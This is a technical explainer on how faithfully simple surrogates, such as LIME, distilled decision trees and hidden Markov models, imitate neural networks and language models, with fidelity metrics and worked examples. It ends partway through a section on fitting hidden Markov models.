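# How faithful are simple surrogate models of complex networks?

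## What a surrogate model is and what makes one faithful

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, usually a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody can read directly. Engineers collect the network's responses to many inputs, or record its internal states, and fit a smaller model to reproduce them. They can then read the smaller model, calculate with it, or run it beside the network as a check. Researchers have extracted decision trees from neural networks in this way since the mid-1990s. Later surrogates include LIME, which explains one prediction at a time, and the hidden Markov models and probabilistic circuits that stand in for language models. Researchers have also built replacement models by swapping parts of a language model for sparser, more readable ones.

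Studying a surrogate is worthwhile only if conclusions about it also hold for the network. Testers can check this fairly easily on inputs like those used to fit the surrogate. It is much harder to check on unusual or adversarial inputs, which matter most for safety.

### Two models and a distribution of inputs

The original model is a function f, and the surrogate is a function g. Given an input x, such as a loan application or the opening of a sentence, f returns an output f(x), which may be a category, a number or a set of probabilities. The surrogate takes the same input and returns the same kind of output. Engineers fit g by searching a restricted family of simple models for the one whose outputs are closest to those of f. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

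"Closest" only has a meaning relative to the distribution D, which is how often each kind of input occurs in, for example, last year's loan applications or sentences sampled from the web. Inputs that come from the same distribution as the fitting data are in-distribution. Inputs that come from a different one, because the bank has opened in a new country or somebody is trying to break the system, are out-of-distribution. The choice of D can affect both the surrogate and its score. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that some common simplifications depend on the network's internal states for one particular collection of inputs, and that even a simplification that uses no data may look faithful on familiar inputs and fail on others.

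A global surrogate imitates f on all inputs. A local surrogate imitates f only near one input, for example one loan applicant and slightly altered versions of that applicant. A simple model can imitate f well in a small region and badly overall, just as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve but not the whole curve. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning how much of the input space it has to handle. A surrogate of the same complexity can track f more closely if it covers less of the input space.

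### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the closeness of g's outputs to f's on a stated distribution of inputs. When the outputs are categories, it is a probability:

fidelity = P( g(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn from D

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) expresses the same quantity as one minus the expected loss, where the loss is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Testers can't run both models on every possible input, so they use a sample and report the share of matches. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for classification.

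If the outputs are numbers, exact matches are rare and the usual measure is R-squared. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines it for a surrogate as

R² = 1 − E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ] / Var( f(x) )

The numerator is the average squared gap between the two models, and the denominator is the variance of f's output. The score is 1 when g reproduces f perfectly on D, 0 when g does no better than always guessing f's average output, and negative when g does worse than that.

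Language models output probabilities over the next token (a word or piece of a word), so comparing two models requires comparing whole distributions. A divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On text sampled from f, no surrogate g can have a lower perplexity than f itself, and the gap between the two measures how unfaithful g is. The perplexity of g on text written by people measures how well g predicts human writing, not how closely it matches f.

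### Fidelity, accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

That last difference is an example of a wider confusion between fidelity, which compares g with f, and accuracy, which compares a model with the right answers. Suppose that f classifies 90% of cases correctly and g matches f on 95% of all cases. The accuracy of g could be anything from 85% to 95%, depending on whether the mismatches fall on cases that f got right or wrong. A surrogate that corrects one of the network's mistakes gains accuracy but loses fidelity. That makes it less useful to someone who wants to understand or anticipate the network's failures, who needs the surrogate to reproduce those mistakes. Eshbaugh also warns that a surrogate can match a network closely and still miss the part of its behaviour that made the network better at the task than a simple model.

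Mechanistic faithfulness is stronger than fidelity because it requires g to reach its outputs by the same intermediate steps as f. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, draws a comparison with sorting algorithms. Many procedures can sort a list, and the sorted list does not reveal which one was used. Likewise, a surrogate can have a low error on familiar inputs while using a different mechanism from f, and it may therefore behave differently from f on unfamiliar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much of the research on explanations tacitly assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The sorting example shows that this assumption can fail.

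Testing for mechanism therefore means perturbing both models and comparing their responses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) define mechanistic faithfulness as how similarly a replacement model and its original respond to perturbations. They build replacements that reproduce the original's output exactly on one chosen prompt, but stress that even this does not guarantee the same mechanism. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) propose a series of increasingly demanding tests for a related problem, in which the surrogate is another full-sized language model that researchers can inspect when they can't inspect the original. Prediction fidelity compares the models' outputs. Attribution fidelity compares how far each output moves when researchers delete part of the input, and mechanistic fidelity compares how the internal states respond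 to the same deletion.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the convincing explanations would accompany the correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the network works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in scoring faithfulness, since people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. However, there is no direct measurement to use instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem,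 because researchers have to rely on proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models.

In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that authors often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. Their own definition of fidelity requires an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning, which is much closer to mechanistic faithfulness than to a match between outputs. Readers who see a high "fidelity" score therefore have to check what the paper compared to calculate it.

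### Tractability depends on the query

Some surrogates are meant to be read, while others make certain calculations possible. Each of these calculations starts from a query, which is a question put to the model. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, call a model tractable for a query if it yields the exact answer in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the input. Time that grows with the square of the size is polynomial, whereas time that doubles with each added variable is exponential and soon becomes impractical.

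The definition applies to a model and a query together, so calling a model tractable makes little sense without naming the query. An ordinary neural classifier predicts a label from a full set of features in one quick pass. Peharz (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that the same classifier offers no sensible way to predict some missing features from the others. Even a model built for probability calculations may quickly compute the chance of a single event, averaging over everything unknown, but have no fast method for finding the most probable combination of all the unknowns.

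A language model can compute the probability of the next token quickly. Computing the exact probability that a banned word appears somewhere in the next 50 tokens is infeasible, because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²³⁵ of them. Sampling gives estimates but takes many runs of the model. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a hidden Markov model to the language model and uses a short calculation to get the exact probability under the hidden Markov model.

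The answer is exact for g, but the question was about f. Suppose that f gives the banned word a probability of 1% at every step and g gives it 0.1%, while both always rank the same harmless token first. Their top choices agree 100% of the time, but over 50 tokens the banned word has about a 40% chance of appearing under f and about a 5% chance under g. Tractability removes the error in the calculation, but not the error from g's imperfect fit to f. It also doesn't make a model readable. A hidden Markov model with thousands of hidden states answers many queries quickly, but nobody could follow it by eye.

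### What each use demands

People use surrogates to explain, monitor, steer or replace a network, and a fit good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

For surrogates used as explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani match local ones to settings where a person reviews each decision, and global ones to validating a system before it makes decisions on its own. When a person reviews each decision, g needs to be accurate only near the case at hand, but it often has to get the mechanism right too, since "the bank refused this loan because of the applicant's income" is a claim about what caused the output. Some infidelity is unavoidable. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary.

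A monitor runs during operation and raises an alarm when the network seems about to do something harmful. It can be crude on ordinary inputs as long as false alarms stay tolerable, but it must stay faithful to f on the harmful cases, which are usually rare and often unlike anything in the fitting data.

Steering means changing a network's output as it is generated. In Yidou-Weng and colleagues' scheme, f gives probabilities for the next token, and g estimates, for each candidate, the chance that the finished text will satisfy some constraint, such as containing no insults. The system multiplies the two numbers for each candidate and rescales the products to sum to one. Rescaling cancels an error that inflates all of g's estimates by the same factor, but not one that favours some candidates over others, so steering depends more on g's relative estimates than on its absolute ones.

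Replacement is the most demanding use, because g has to handle every input without f to fall back on. The surrogate should then be judged by its accuracy on the task, since there is little merit in copying the network's mistakes. Dembinsky and colleagues advise comparing a surrogate with an equally simple model trained directly on the data. If that model does as well, deriving the surrogate from the network has gained nothing.

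### A perfect score with the wrong mechanism

A small example shows how fidelity can be misleading. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The two are always equal in the fitting data. The network uses only the first feature, so f(x) = x₁, while the surrogate happens to use only the second, so g(x) = x₂.

g matches f on all the fitting data and on any test data from the same source, so its fidelity on that data is 100% and its accuracy equals that of f, whatever the task. No amount of such data could show which feature f uses, so the choice of x₂ depended on arbitrary details of the fitting method.

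If both models stay the same but D changes so that the features are independent fair coin flips, the four combinations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are equally likely. The models agree on (0,0) and (1,1) and disagree on the other two, so fidelity falls to 50%, which is what g would score by guessing at random. If D instead changed so that the features always had opposite values, fidelity would be zero.

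*The Secrets of Machine Learning* notes that explanation models often depend on different variables from the original because features are often correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead its users about whether to trust a model. They consider a network that uses a forbidden feature such as race. If other features together reveal a person's race, a surrogate can reproduce the network's decisions from those features without using race as an input.

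The remedy in the toy case is to test an input on which x₁ and x₂ differ. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models train, recommends a general form of this test, in which the data is shifted so that the supposed mechanism stays intact while the competing shortcuts break. This is simple when there are two features and somebody already suspects the second, but a tester facing thousands of features has to guess which ones to vary separately.

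High average fidelity can also hide failures on rare inputs, even when D stays the same. Suppose that one input in a thousand is dangerous, and that g matches f on every ordinary input but on none of the dangerous ones. Its fidelity is still 99.9%. In general, if the models disagree on a share ε of all inputs, and a share δ of inputs is dangerous, the only guarantee is that they agree on at least 1 − ε/δ of the dangerous ones, which is zero here. Guaranteeing 99% agreement on the dangerous inputs from the average alone would require an overall fidelity of 99.999%. Random testing may miss the problem, since a sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no dangerous ones. If an attacker chooses the inputs, dangerous ones will be more common than one in a thousand.

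## How LIME and distilled decision trees are built

LIME and tree distillation need only the outputs of the original model f on chosen inputs. Most of those inputs are artificial, so the method largely determines the distribution on which the surrogate has to match f. LIME generates variants of a single input and fits a linear model to f's outputs on them, which gives a local surrogate. Tree distillation generates inputs across the whole range of the data and fits one decision tree to f's outputs, which gives a global surrogate.

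### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works in five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Write the input as a row of ones, with a one for each part.
2. Make several thousand variants by switching parts off at random. Each variant has a row of ones and zeros, z′, in which a zero marks a missing part. The variant itself, z, is a text without those words or an image with those patches painted over.
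3. Run f on every variant and record the output, for example the probability of a certain category.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
5. Fit a linear model g to the weighted records, using only a few of the parts. The coefficient of each part is its estimated contribution to the prediction, and the list of coefficients is the explanation.

For tables of numbers, LIME usually starts by dividing each numerical feature into ranges. A "part" is then a statement such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8", an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020).

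The five steps approximately solve this problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation for the input x, and G is the family of permitted surrogates, in this case linear models. The first term, L, is the infidelity of g near x:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

π_x(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

The sum runs over all the variants. D is a distance measure, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A variant at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original input, and one at distance 2σ counts about 2% as much.

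The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any model that uses more than K parts, which rules out such models. Finding the best model with K parts takes too long, so they choose the parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

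One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which could not be detected from its accuracy score.

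Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they had trained to be simple enough that they could list the features behind each prediction, at most ten of them. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. No such list is available for complex networks, which are also more likely to break LIME's assumptions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that there may be no faithful linear explanation if f is strongly non-linear even close to x. The parts chosen to represent the input can also be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why.

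### An interaction that disappears

A small example shows what a linear surrogate loses. Let f be x₁ AND x₂, so f is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise. There are four possible variants, all weighted equally for now.

The least-squares coefficient of x₁ is the average of f when x₁ is present, which is 0.5, minus its average when x₁ is absent, which is 0. By symmetry x₂ also gets 0.5. The constant then has to bring the average of g to 0.25, the average of f, so

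g = −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

| x₁, x₂ | f | g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of f is 0.1875, so R² is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Adding x₁ raises f by 1 if x₂ is present and by 0 if x₂ is absent, but it raises g by 0.5 in both cases. g therefore loses the interaction between x₁ and x₂ that makes f an AND.

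The coefficients can't distinguish x₁ AND x₂ from x₁ OR x₂ or from the average of x₁ and x₂. All three functions give coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, and only the constant differs. If f is 1 only when exactly one part is present, both coefficients and R² are zero, although the output depends entirely on the two parts.

Real networks have interactions of this kind. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) examine a photograph that an image network labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME gave one patch a coefficient of about 0.4 and the patch beside it about 0.3. With everything except the first patch painted over, the network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. The linear model predicted that restoring the second patch would add about 30 percentage points, but it added four. The two patches were largely interchangeable, which a sum of separate contributions cannot represent.

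### What the neighbourhood does

Changing the weights changes the answer, even when f and x stay the same. Suppose that the input in the AND example has both parts present, and that D² is the number of missing parts. A variant with one missing part then has weight w = exp(−1/σ²), and the variant with both missing has weight w². Working through the weighted least squares gives

g = −p² + p·x₁ + p·x₂, with p = 1/(1 + w) and R² = 2p/(1 + p)

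With a very wide kernel, p is 0.5, the same as with equal weights. At σ = 1 each coefficient is 0.73 and R² is 0.84. At σ = 0.5 each coefficient is 0.98 and R² is 0.99. The narrow kernel describes f better near the input, where removing either part reduces the output to 0. It is less accurate further away, because as the kernel narrows, g approaches −1 when both parts are missing, while f is 0. No single set of coefficients is best for every neighbourhood, and theorists have proved a more general version of this.

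In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) work out what LIME's coefficients mean for numerical inputs. They study a simplified LIME that draws variants from a bell curve of width σ around x and weights them equally. With enough samples, each coefficient equals the average slope of f in that direction across the neighbourhood. They also prove an upper limit, inversely proportional to σ, on how fast the explanation can change as x moves. A wider neighbourhood therefore gives steadier explanations but averages over behaviour further from x.

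LIME's default kernel width for tables is ¾√n for n features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* is too wide to count as local. In their tests on a neural network that classifies wines from 13 features, LIME's typical error in the predicted probability was 0.06 at a width of 0.1. At the default width it was 0.50, which makes the surrogate useless as a description of the network's probabilities.

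*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives exact formulas for LIME's coefficients when f is linear. The coefficients are proportional to the true slopes, but poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features altogether. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the analysis and finds that a coefficient can cancel to zero at certain kernel widths.

For images, the neighbourhood also depends on how the software removes a patch. LIME normally fills the patch with its average colour, so a patch of snow becomes an off-white block that still looks like snow. Sokol and Flach repeated their dog experiment using black instead. With only the most important patch visible, the probability of "Eskimo dog" fell from 77% to 9%, and the network gave a higher probability to "Siberian husky". The top two patches also swapped places in the explanation, although the pattern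 of missing patches was the same in both experiments. Neither colour is correct, because an image network has no input that represents a missing patch.

### Why repeated runs differ

LIME chooses its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical, but Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, because another seed would still give a different explanation.

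In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace much of the variation to LIME's weights. They consider an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's default for images, and again let D² be the number of missing patches. A variant with one missing patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with ten missing patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random switching usually removes about half the patches, and only about 2 in 100,000 draws have at most one missing, so almost every variant in a typical sample has negligible weight.

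The standard software also adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the coefficients. When the error term is tiny, this penalty dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero. The ranking of the patches then depends on which variants happen to be sampled. Tan and colleagues compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from different runs on ImageNet photographs. The overlap score was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 variants per run, so two runs typically shared about 11 of the 20 patches.

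These figures depend heavily on the distance measure, so a kernel width means little unless the measure is also given. Sokol and Flach describe a version that uses cosine distance and a slightly different kernel formula. In that version, a variant with half its patches missing has a weight of about 0.5 at the same nominal width.

Tan and colleagues also prove how many variants are enough. For d parts, the coefficients come within ε of their limiting values with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of variants is of the order of

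ε⁻² · d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

The factor 2^(8d) multiplies the requirement by 256 for every extra part. Their remedy is to build the weights into the sampling. Each part stays in with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is the p of the AND example, and every variant then counts equally. The limiting explanation is the same as LIME's, but the sufficient number falls to the order of

ε⁻² · d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

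Both formulas give a number of variants that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so comparing them does not prove that LIME needs exponentially more. The formulas are also very loose. At the default width, the second contains a factor of about 10²⁸, yet Tan and colleagues report stable explanations after 200 to 400 variants.

That result also needs care, because at a width of 0.25 the sampling formula removes any given patch only about once in ten million draws. A sample of 400 would almost always be 400 copies of the original image. A ridge fit to identical copies gives every patch the same coefficient, so the explanation is perfectly stable but contains no information. The comparison is more meaningful at larger widths, where the new sampling still needed fewer variants than LIME for similar stability.

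### Repairs to the sampling and the surrogate

Sampling variants from the region where the surrogate is supposed to work can improve fidelity as well as stability. A second version of GLIME keeps variants close to the original image by adding small random changes instead of painting over patches. Shrestha and colleagues sample from a ball around the input and replace LIME's linear model with a spline, a chain of line segments whose slope can change from one to the next. Averaged over five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths, this cut LIME's error by 64.8%. An earlier method called LEMON, which samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear model, cut it by 47%, so most of the gain seems to come from the sampling. The test points also came from that ball, which favoured both methods over LIME.

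Other repairs replace the linear model with a small decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives an output at the end, or leaf, of each branch. A tree with three leaves reproduces the AND example perfectly. It first checks whether x₁ is present and outputs 0 if not. Otherwise it checks x₂ and outputs 1 if x₂ is present and 0 if not.

*Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes this substitution. In tests on eight tabular datasets, with a random forest as the original model, its R² was on average 0.32 higher than LIME's. The gain was large for one class of iris flowers, from 0.17 to 0.99, but small for the diabetes data, from 0.73 to 0.80. Stability improved less consistently. The average disagreement between runs fell by only 0.02, and on ionosphere, a radar dataset, it rose from 0.28 to 0.41. The test favoured a tree surrogate because a random forest is itself a collection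 of trees.

A neural network is a harder test, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran one in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. They compared linear models, ordinary trees and neural decision trees, whose sharp yes-or-no splits become gradual ones that the software can fine-tune. The original model was a network with four hidden layers. These are the R² scores on four of their eight datasets:

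| Dataset | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The ordinary tree beat the linear model on six of the eight datasets and did much worse on the other two. A tree approximates a slope with constant steps, so it needs many leaves if f is nearly linear around the input. The neural trees matched the network better on most datasets but varied more between runs. On the digits data, the similarity between repeated explanations was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear model.

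LIMEtree, Sokol and Flach's method, fits a single tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so that the explanations for "husky" and "Eskimo dog" can't contradict each other. An image with d patches has 2^d on-off variants, and a tree with one leaf per variant can match f's output exactly on all of them. The dog photograph had 11 patches, so this tree would need up to 2,048 leaves. Such a tree is a lookup table for one image, and its perfect fidelity covers only versions of that image with patches painted over in the chosen colour. This exact match isn't guaranteed for tabular data, because many different inputs fall into the same ranges.

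Smaller trees lose the guarantee. In the published version, *LIMETREE* (2025), trees were more faithful than LIME at about two-thirds of LIME's complexity. But this measure makes trees look simpler than they are, because it compares a tree's depth with LIME's number of coefficients. With 12 patches, a tree at two-thirds of LIME's complexity has a depth of eight and up to 256 leaves, while LIME has 12 coefficients.

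### Distilling a whole network into one tree

A global tree has to approximate f everywhere, so its builders start with the data that trained f and replace the labels with f's outputs. An ordinary tree-learning program would soon run out of data, because each split divides the examples between two branches. After five levels of even splits, 400 examples become about 12 per branch, and choices based on so few examples are mostly noise.

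Because f can label any input, the builders can create more labeled examples. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, does this. Before choosing a split, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point. If the training data supply too few, it generates new ones by drawing a random value for each feature within the path's limits, then uses the network to label them.

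TREPAN draws each feature separately, which ignores correlations between features. This helps when two features are always equal in the data, as in the earlier toy example, because independent draws produce inputs on which they differ. But the tree may also waste splits on combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate samples that are closer to the training data. They fit a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs and sample from the part of the mixture inside the current branch. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards samples outside the branch, which leaves very few for deep branches.

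Next, the program chooses a split by trying many questions of the form "is feature i at most t?" and keeping the one that best separates f's answers. Bastani and colleagues score the mixture of answers in a branch with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_y², where p_y is the share of inputs in the branch that f labels y. It is 0 if all the answers are the same and 0.5 if two answers are equally common. The gain from a split is the impurity before it minus the impurity of the two new branches, each weighted by its share of the inputs. For AND, the impurity is 0.375 at the start and 0.25 after a split on x₁, a gain of 0.125. A split on x₂ in the mixed branch then reduces the impurity to zero.

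The procedure is greedy. It picks the best split at each step without looking ahead, which can fail. If f is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, neither feature predicts f on its own, so every first split has zero gain. The idealised algorithm stops when the gain is zero, leaving a single leaf that agrees with f half the time, although two levels of splits would reproduce f exactly. With a finite sample, chance would probably give one of the splits a small positive gain, and the algorithm could then go on to reproduce f.

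Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree approaches the idealised greedy tree as the number of samples grows. They don't prove that the greedy tree is close to f, and their result covers only inputs from the fitted mixture, so it gives no guarantee if the data shift.

TREPAN first extends the unfinished branch with the most room for improvement, which it calculates by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch stops growing when it is very likely that nearly all of its inputs get the same answer from the network. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 splits in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

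Many tree-learning programs also grow a large tree and then prune branches that reflect accidents of the sample. In distillation, the natural test for a branch is whether it improves agreement with f on fresh inputs. Craven and Shavlik pruned only the ordinary trees they used for comparison and relied on the size limit for their own.

Distilled trees vary between runs too, since the extra samples are random. In a model of diabetes risk, Bastani and colleagues found that two of their trees had the same question at 52% of corresponding positions with 2,000 samples per split, and at 67% with 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%. Lu and Lee (2025) explain in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* that the problem worsens with depth because a small change in an early split changes the data for every split below it. Their program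 repeats the sampling about 100 times at each split and keeps the most common choice. They also prove that a split stabilizes as the sample grows if there is a unique best split and the samples cover the input space evenly. Even coverage takes more computation as the number of features grows, and they recommend it for fewer than about 20 continuous features.

### What a tree makes easy

The path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf shows every step in one of the tree's decisions. A tree of depth ten reaches an answer in at most ten comparisons, and a reader can follow each one.

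A program can also list all the leaves. If every split tests one feature, each leaf covers a simple block of inputs, such as incomes between 20,000 and 30,000 with at least one missed payment. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its tree ever refuses an applicant who earns over 50,000 and has never missed a payment. The program checks whether the block of any leaf marked "refuse" overlaps that description. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features, so the query is tractable. VIPER, a method for distilling control policies into trees, relies on this kind of simplicity for verification. If the program finds an overlap, the bank has a specific case to try on the original network. If it finds none, the tree never refuses such an applicant, but the network still might.

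More complicated splits weaken these advantages. TREPAN can combine several conditions in one split, such as whether at least two of three hold. Craven and Shavlik had to restrict the reuse of features in such splits, because otherwise finding an input that reaches a given branch could become a hard logic problem. But these splits made the trees compact. For recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, a conventional program needed 155 splits, while TREPAN used ten and agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases.

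As a tree gets deeper, it becomes hard to read much faster than it becomes hard to compute. A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves, and one of depth ten, the maximum that Tilia considers, has 1,024. A computer can check all the leaves quickly, and a person can still follow any one path, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. Bastani and colleagues tested trees with 31 nodes, counting both splits and leaves, on 46 graduate students who knew machine learning, and found the trees at least as easy to use as lists or sets of rules.

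Much smaller trees can still be hard to use. In a pilot study of eight people, *LIMETREE* used an image with only three parts, so the tree had at most eight leaves, each with probabilities for six classes. The participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, but they all rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy.

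## How hidden Markov models and probabilistic circuits stand in for a language model

LIME and distilled trees imitate a network that gives one output for each input. A language model writes one token at a time, and many questions about it concern text it has not written yet, such as whether a reply will contain an insult or whether a program will close all its brackets. For these questions, researchers use surrogates that model whole sequences and let them quickly calculate the exact probability of such an event.

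### Why the language model cannot do the sum itself

Let x≤t be the tokens written so far and α the event in question. Under the language model f, its probability is

f(α | x≤t) = Σ f(x>t | x≤t), summed over every continuation x>t for which α holds

This sum was infeasible in the earlier 50-token example because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. Each of f's next-token probabilities depends on the entire text so far, so there is no obvious shortcut. If two continuations differ in one early word, their probabilities can differ at every later step, and a program can't reuse its work on one for the other.

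Sampling continuations works well for common events, but estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% of the true value takes about a million samples. A system that steers the text would need such an estimate for every candidate next token. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether α will hold, but Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* that each new family of constraints needs its own training data.

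### The backward recursion

A hidden Markov model (HMM) simplifies the problem by making the future depend on very little. It has h hidden states and is in one of them at each position. At each step it moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The joint probability of the tokens and the states is

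g(x₁…xₙ, z₁…zₙ) = p(z₁) · p(x₁ | z₁) · Π p(z_t | z_t₋₁) · p(x_t | z_t), with t running from 2 to n

Earlier tokens affect later ones only through the current state, so a program can do the calculation once per state instead of once for every text that leads to it. But the number of states limits how much information about the past can affect later tokens.

An HMM might have two states, calm and heated. At each step, it moves from calm to heated with probability 0.1 and from heated to calm with probability 0.3. Otherwise it stays in the same state. The new state then emits a banned word with probability 0.01 if calm and 0.2 if heated.

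Let B_k(z) be the probability that the next k tokens contain no banned word, starting from state z. With no tokens left, B₀ is 1. For larger k, with b(z′) as the chance that state z′ emits a banned word,

B_k(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) · (1 − b(z′)) · B_k₋₁(z′), summed over the possible new states z′

For one token this gives

B₁(calm) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971

B₁(heated) = 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.857

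The calculation for two tokens reuses these numbers:

B₂(calm) = 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.971 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.857 = 0.934

B₂(heated) = 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.971 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.857 = 0.768

The chance of at least one banned word in the next two tokens is therefore about 6.6% from calm and 23.2% from heated. The computation time grows linearly with the number of tokens, so fifty tokens require only 200 terms, although there are 2⁵⁰ possible paths through the hidden states. Over fifty tokens, the chance is about 91% from calm and 93% from heated. The starting state hardly matters by then, because the HMM has had time to switch back and forth.

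This is called the backward algorithm because it starts at the end of the text. A forward algorithm goes through the tokens already written and calculates how likely each state is now. If it gives calm 80% and heated 20%, the chance of a banned word in the next two tokens is 0.8 × 6.6% + 0.2 × 23.2%, or about 9.9%. The backward values don't depend on the text so far, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every text. The same recursion works when the symbols are an agent's actions instead of tokens.

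As with any surrogate, these answers are exact only for the HMM. If the real process moved from calm to heated with probability 0.2 and otherwise matched the HMM, the true chance from calm would be 10.9%, not 6.6%.

### Fitting the HMM to the network

The usual way to distil a language model into an HMM is to sample a large number of texts from the language model and fit the HMM's tables to them. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced a system called GeLaTo that does this. They choose the tables that give the sampled texts the highest probability, which is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

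D(f ‖ g) = average of [ log f(x) − log g(x) ], over texts x sampled from f

The first term doesn't depend on g, so only the second affects the fit. Since the average is over f's own samples, the fit gets much worse when g gives a low probability to text that f often produces, but g's errors on text that f rarely produces have almost no effect.

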